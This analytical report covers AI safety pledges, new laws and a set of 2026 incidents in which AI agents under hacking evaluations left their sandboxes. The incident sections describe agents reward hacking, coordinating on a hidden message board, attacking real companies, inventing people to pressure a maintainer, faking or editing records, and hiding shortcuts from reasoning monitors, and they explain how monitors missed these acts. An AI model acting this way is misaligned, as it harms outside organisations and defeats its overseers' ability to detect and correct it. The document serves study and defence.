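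The strength of this argument depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if a careful company stays in front, 15% if it pauses and a careless rival takes the lead, and 2% if both pause. If p is the chance that the rival follows, pausing reduces the danger only when

15% × (1 − p) + 2% × p < 5%,

which requires p to be above about 77%. With these numbers, a company that doubts its rivals would follow has a good reason to continue. But the company estimates the numbers itself, and it earns money by continuing. If every company reasons this way, nobody pauses, however dangerous the models become.

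Competition was also foreseeable, because the companies already had strong rivals when they signed the Seoul commitments. The commitments make no exception for what competitors do. The clause that lets companies change their approach may formally cover the new policies, but the promise to stop was the central part of the agreement.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. The institute reports that all these offers depend on several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stopping together on terms each could verify. None has offered to go first, and the proposals do not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

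Dangerous abilities still affect how companies release models. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. But companies have weakened their promises to stop when adequate safeguards are not ready, which is when keeping a pledge requires the greatest sacrifice.

### From promises to law

Governments began to make parts of the framework system compulsory in 2025 and 2026. The Next Web reported on the European Commission's new powers in August 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the three American state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the audits.

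| Law | Date | Main requirements or powers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
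| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's law, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law requires a large developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it, according to the text that METR quotes, so breaking a commitment in the framework can be illegal. But the developer writes the framework and defines its thresholds, so it can reduce its legal duties by weakening it. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, is stricter on this point because it calls for measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

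For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, New York's largest fine for a first violation would be $1 million (0.005% of revenue), while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million (3%). A small fine may still matter if a public violation damages the company's reputation or helps people who sue it.

American officials have also used older powers. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. The department cited national security.

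The newest promises are voluntary again. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This would partly meet researchers' 2020 proposal for third-party audits, although each company would hire its own auditor. As of 5 December the audits were still only promised. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors must be hired.

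## AI agents that left their test environments, 2026

Safety frameworks require developers to test how well a new model can hack before they release it. In several of these tests in 2026, models broke into the computers of real organisations. The testers' reports show which of the defences researchers had long recommended were in use at the time.

In most of the tests, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. To measure the model's full ability, testers turn off the filters that stop ordinary users from hacking with it, which leaves safety largely dependent on the sandbox.

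### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test called ExploitGym and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied software to their sandboxes, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

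Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. They estimate in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

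The agents were trying to cheat. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

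The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible.

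### Test machines left online

Anthropic started searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests built with Irregular, an outside security firm. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but somebody had left the test machines connected by mistake.

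The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that it was real. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third, an unreleased research model, broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised the target was real.

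In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed, which took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. By the time of that report, Anthropic had also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a security flaw. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple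 companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

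### Isolation

The table grades the defences as they stood during the tests.

| Defence | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Partial: a shared service stayed connected | Absent by mistake | Absent by choice |
| Filters against hacking | Switched off | Switched off | Switched off |
| Instructions setting limits on targets | None described | Absent | Absent |
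| Live monitoring | Partial: general security alerts | Partial: some high-risk tests | Partial: general security alerts |
| Prompt shutdown after an alert | Partial: only after the attack | Not tested: nobody noticed | In place |

OpenAI had blocked its test machines from reaching the internet directly, but they could fetch software through a service that was connected to it. Many agents also shared one login for that service, contrary to the principle of least privilege, and used it to leave one another messages. In early July their activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login and closed the routes it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. As Wiener pointed out in 1964, fail-safe design does little against a danger nobody has recognised.

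Anthropic's failure was simpler. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the set-up of the test environment. Meta and Google also used the outside tester Irregular, so mistakes at one supplier exposed outsiders to models from three competing developers. Hiring an outside tester doesn't add a safeguard unless somebody checks its work.

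A clearer instruction might have helped and would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic did not specify in its prompts which systems the models could attack. It told the models they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

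The missing product safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 12 would still have taken part, and it took only one agent to start the board.

### Monitoring

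OpenAI already had programs that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting, and flag signs of trouble. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had expanded that monitoring since the attack, so the July version might have done worse.

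Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample of those transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶). Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch rare, serious faults, though it can measure how often common ones occur.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. In a letter, the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US House, pointed out that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident, which Anthropic found in August, strengthens that criticism.

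AISI did better with ordinary security software, which on 28 July flagged traffic leaving through a network that hides the sender's identity. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. By then the unauthorised activity had lasted up to three days, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner.

### Escalation

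People and software at OpenAI detected signs of trouble several times before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed these signs or failed to act on them.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board |
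| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken control of the shared service | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of login details | Stopped the test, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The late-May observation came about six weeks before the breach on 11 July. Staff treated the June and July alerts as software faults and repaired the software. Someone who knew about all three events might have recognised that a group of agents kept looking for ways out. As at AECL after the first Tyler overdose, information held within the organisation had not reached the people who needed it.

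OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. It is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

### A warning shot or an operational failure

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". In July Anthropic judged its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic's models had left test environments that were not closed off, and their instructions had stated that nothing outside was real.

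By September Anthropic had largely abandoned that view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm.

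In its first report, AISI was more cautious about its own case. It called the evidence mixed and could not yet say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. But when someone publicly challenged the agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In some runs, an agent went outside the exercise even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

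The cases involving Irregular allow a rough comparison, because models from different developers were tested in set-ups with similar mistakes. Willison quotes a news report in which Google says that Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that it was in a real company's systems. Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion about its target and kept attacking. The scenarios differed, and the account of Gemini's behaviour comes from Google itself, but an open internet connection cannot explain why one model stopped and the other did not. Stopping may also be partly luck. Anthropic's research model had stopped by itself, but when Anthropic re-ran it, it usually continued the attack.

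Operational failures therefore explain how most of the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there.

METR and Redwood Research's assessment supports a similar reading of OpenAI's case. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the assessment in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reporting that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is reward hacking on a much larger scale than the boat race of 2016. Working together also weakened the agents' restraint. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, though no person had approved anything. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to obstruct the theft of private data.

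The assessment is valuable but narrow. OpenAI set the period it covered and could remove non-public information, though the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The review *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

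Some critics reject the word "rogue" in headlines such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), and they have a good case. People had told these models to hack, switched off their filters and sometimes given them impossible tasks. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise. But instructions to attack a practice computer did not cover attacking Hugging Face or deceiving a volunteer.

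OpenAI's case also fits the broad definition of loss of control, because the agents acted against the company's intentions and the company's first attempt to correct them failed within days. The case does not fit the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because OpenAI regained control soon after it understood what was happening.

### Repairs

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and, on 25 July, stopped all work that trained or ran the model. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

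OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough programs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a substantial expense, and a company under competitive pressure would have a reason to cut it.

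OpenAI also set a time limit for responding to alerts. The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the approach taken on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

An hour may still be too long, because in the Hugging Face attack, agents posted stolen login details to their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data from the company's servers. The rule would work best if monitors caught the earlier steps, which took days. OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

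Anthropic's tests now use a new program that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's trials, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. The company also paused cybersecurity tests and some training, and it now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed. AISI is adding live monitoring and will require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

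In tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, models strayed when they could not complete a task as intended, or believed they could not. Anthropic therefore wants testers to confirm that every task has a solution, and OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that faulty training tasks also contribute to this behaviour. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the same model before this training behaved much less badly. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the tasks it was using for training because of cheating, faults or similar problems.

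In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better, but still took one roughly 30% of the time.

Live monitoring of these tests was only partial before the incidents. It is now closer to being fully in place, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the companies themselves. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

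### What monitors can miss

Much of the new monitoring depends on models writing down what they are doing. OpenAI's agents wrote very openly about their actions in their reasoning, even when they planned to fool the scorer. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

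Anthropic found a different weakness when it ran new monitors on its old incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact for signs of sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the most worrying incident, the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. A person or program that checks a model by reading its explanation can make the same mistake as the model, so the check is not independent. The live program that blocks dangerous actions did catch this case.

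Records of agents' actions are not completely reliable either. METR found that agents had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples were small tests and easy to spot, but they show that agents were working out how to fake records.

Training can accidentally make hidden behaviour more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like success to anyone reading only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty equally well by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning.

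Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Avoiding such penalties is difficult because training systems are complicated. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and it rebuilt much of its training software partly to prevent this.

In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

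### Calls to slow down

Several researchers said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If so, developers need either safer models or more time to make them. On 31 August Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Some of its leaders and many of its employees had already signed a letter asking for more coordination.

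In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of the company's former researchers called for AI development to slow down. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competing companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a developer will sometimes stop even if its rivals don't, at least briefly and after its own systems have failed. In a longer slowdown, each company expects to lose ground unless its rivals stop too, the same problem that weakened the companies' earlier pledges.

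Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called for a recall. OpenAI had never released the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a product recall would not have prevented it. Prevention would have required limits on what developers do with models inside their own laboratories.

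## Why recommended defences came late

AISI and Anthropic ran hacking tests in 2026 on machines with an open internet connection, about 50 years after Saltzer and Schroeder described isolation as a basic form of protection. Developers have been late with so many defences that the causes are probably more general than carelessness in individual cases. The main possible causes are competition, organisational drift, the difficulty of foreseeing harm in time, the lack of a working defence, and reasonable doubt about the warnings.

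### Competition

Many AI company employees blame competition. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi counted 1,224 employees who had signed a July 2026 statement that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modelled how such pressure could affect safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so e measures how much the team minds losing.

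Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting an equally safe rival win. But the team would have won 1 time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

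Each extra team lowers s, because a team with little chance of winning has little to lose by gambling. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams can sometimes lower the risk. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, adding teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

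Secrecy seems less useful when companies are trying to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people copy a reckless rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more money but carried a growing risk of a setback. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 80% higher after the opponent had just made one, and players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. But the result needs repeating, because the researchers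 looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their main predictions, about the size of the risk and people's attitudes to it.

Competition can also improve safety. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice may lose customers to another agency. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Tsoy found, using a theoretical model, that competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The developer that supplies their AI may still spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, which harm many people who are not customers. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders or is hard to trace.

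This explanation fits AISI less well, because AISI is a government body with no product to sell. It still chose to leave its test machines online and relied on general security alerts.

If competition is the problem, companies could agree to slow down, but such an agreement may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege the companies coordinated largely on 12 September. That day, Amodei published an essay urging an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal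 agreement* (2026), they accept that a company may slow down by itself but object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut".

Publicly agreeing with an essay is weaker evidence of a deal than a signed contract. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, though, and Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter companies from joint safety testing. This fear may help explain why companies have not acted together, but not why a company failed to seal its own sandbox, which it could have done without anyone else's consent.

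### Organisational drift

Organisations can get used to a danger without deciding to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, after studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen that flights were eroding the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because cold might make the seals fail. By then the burden was on them to show that the launch was unsafe. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

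Past success was poor evidence of safety. Space shuttles had flown 24 times without such a disaster before Challenger was lost in 1986. But if the risk had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96²⁴).

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies face the same pressures. Commercial rivalry makes safety work look like an obstacle, and staff take a release without incident as evidence that the next model will be safe. Safety teams work apart from the people who decide on releases, so those people may not hear the teams' concerns. Companies also write and enforce their own safety frameworks. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee,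 before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June 2026 fits this account, since staff saw no need to stop the test and so let it continue. But Barkett and colleagues argue from analogy, and their three cases (the third is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant) all ended in failure. If 100 organisations worked under these pressures and 3 had a disaster, someone who studied only those 3 would find the pressures every time and miss the 97 that had no disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also concede that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was.

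They suggest that a company is learning if it revises its safety policy in response to new safety information, and drifting if it does so in response to competitors. By this test, the pledges that companies weakened while citing their rivals look like drift. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave public reasons for those changes, whereas NASA's managers believed the launch was safe. Competition is the better explanation because the companies seem to have acted deliberately.

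### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a dilemma that may apply to any new invention. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the first half: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time the need is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive.

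For example, developers train a language model to behave well only after it has learned to predict text. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) says that this order did not come from a long research programme. Early models could do so little that researchers concentrated on making them more capable. When more people began to worry about the models' behaviour, developers kept the established method and added corrections at the end.

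Aydin and colleagues compare these corrections to the safety devices on early nuclear reactors, whose basic designs had serious weaknesses. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 prompted extensive research on reactors that are safe by design. Aydin and colleagues propose building values into a model's training text from the start, but they have only sketched this approach and have not tested it.

Researchers had foreseen many of AI's harms, however, unlike the harms in Collingridge's account. In 1960, Wiener described a machine with a badly chosen goal, and Greshake and colleagues warned about hidden instructions before most of today's agents existed. Developers could reply that they also heard many warnings about harms that never occurred, and could not tell in advance which warnings to act on.

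Late changes are not always difficult, either. OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The dilemma best explains weaknesses deep in a system's design, such as a language model's inability to separate instructions from data.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recommends that governments start with rules that help people identify and study risks, then decide on further restrictions with better evidence. Laws that require incident reports begin to serve this purpose.

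### Defences that did not work well enough

Some defences were late because nobody knew how to build them. Researchers repeatedly broke published protections against adversarial examples, and prompt injection still has no complete fix. Other defences worked but made the product worse. Adversarial training, for example, would have made a company's classifier less accurate than those of competitors that didn't use it.

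This explains why a product lacked a defence, but not why a company released it anyway. A bank, for instance, could use an agent to summarise public documents and wait for better protection before letting it make payments. The lack of a defence may also reflect how little companies spent on looking for one. The explanation also does not cover the failures of 2026, when OpenAI let many agents share one login and Anthropic did not check that its test machines were offline, because engineers had known how to prevent both mistakes for decades.

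### Reasonable doubt

Developers also had reason to think the warnings were wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were much like amateurs', and more than a third of all the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away.

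More recent forecasts have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In 2021, forecasters hired by Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", expected the best AI to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it scored about 50%. The poor record of forecasting is therefore a reason to be uncertain rather than confident that nothing will happen.

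Surveys suggest that most AI researchers were uncertain rather than dismissive. Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. Both times, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 48% to 70%.

The estimates are unreliable. In 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same odds on full automation of every occupation by 2116, though the two achievements are nearly the same. Still, the surveys are decent evidence of what researchers believed. Someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe can reasonably oppose a ban on AI, but has little excuse for skipping a cheap safeguard.

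Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case against the warnings in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They argue that AI will also spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because better methods must first become useful products and organisations must then learn to use them. This should give society time to adapt. They consider catastrophic loss of control speculative and prefer defences close to the point of harm. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing, so they would rely more on the recipient's email filter.

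The attack on Hugging Face fits this view poorly, because the agents harmed an outside company before any customer had adopted the main model involved. But the damage was limited, and many of the repairs were the ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as monitoring and least privilege. Their argument is a reason to doubt the need for a pause, but it does not justify developers' neglect of those controls.

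In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects to the idea of a "rogue" model because people choose a model's training data, write its principles and set its limits. On this view, a model that misbehaves has reached a situation they did not foresee. Singhal argues that safety frameworks focus on faults in the model and overlook the people and systems around it. If so, warnings about rebellious machines may have helped delay the recommended defences by drawing attention away from more ordinary problems, such as an open network connection.

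Another reason for doubt is that some of the people giving warnings sell AI. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, charges that such fears conveniently hurt Anthropic's competitors. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Trump himself rejected the September calls for regulation and, according to Fortune, has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

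One reply is that a warning can be true even if it helps the person who gives it. Wiener and Weizenbaum had no AI company to promote, and Hinton left one to speak freely. Lockwood quotes Amodei asking for laws that would bind AI companies in general. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. But an honest warning can still come with a self-serving proposal, such as a rule that only a rich company could afford to follow, so each proposed rule needs to be judged separately.

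### Which recommendations developers adopted quickly

Developers might adopt a defence sooner if it is cheap, if it helps the business, or if a public failure has just shown the need for it.

| Defence | Cheap | Helped the business | Followed a public failure | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Fairly | Yes | No | Before ChatGPT's release |
| Access to GPT-3 through an API | Yes | Yes | No | Before wide use |
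| Five-exchange limit on Bing's chats | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Ten days after launch |
| Instruction not to use the internet in Anthropic's tests | Yes | No | Yes | After the 2026 break-ins |
| Wider live monitoring at OpenAI | No | No | Yes | Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack |
| Separate models for planning and reading | No | No | No | Not known in any public product |

These are six of many examples from seven decades of recommendations, so they suggest a pattern but cannot prove it. The two defences in place before deployment at scale both helped the business. Being easy to adopt made little difference on its own. Anthropic could have added one sentence to its test instructions at any time, but did so only after its models had broken into real companies.

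A public failure can persuade a company to pay for a defence that doesn't increase sales, as happened with OpenAI's monitoring. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Lawmakers reacted too. The sponsors of three state laws called the year's incidents a "warning shot" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But relying on failures to prompt defences is dangerous, because the first failure harms someone and the harm may be serious.

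The filters against weapons that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are an exception to the pattern. They had no obvious commercial benefit and no known disaster had prompted them, but Anthropic had already promised such safeguards in its safety framework. A company may find it easier to accept a costly defence if it has set the conditions for it before a finished product is waiting for release.
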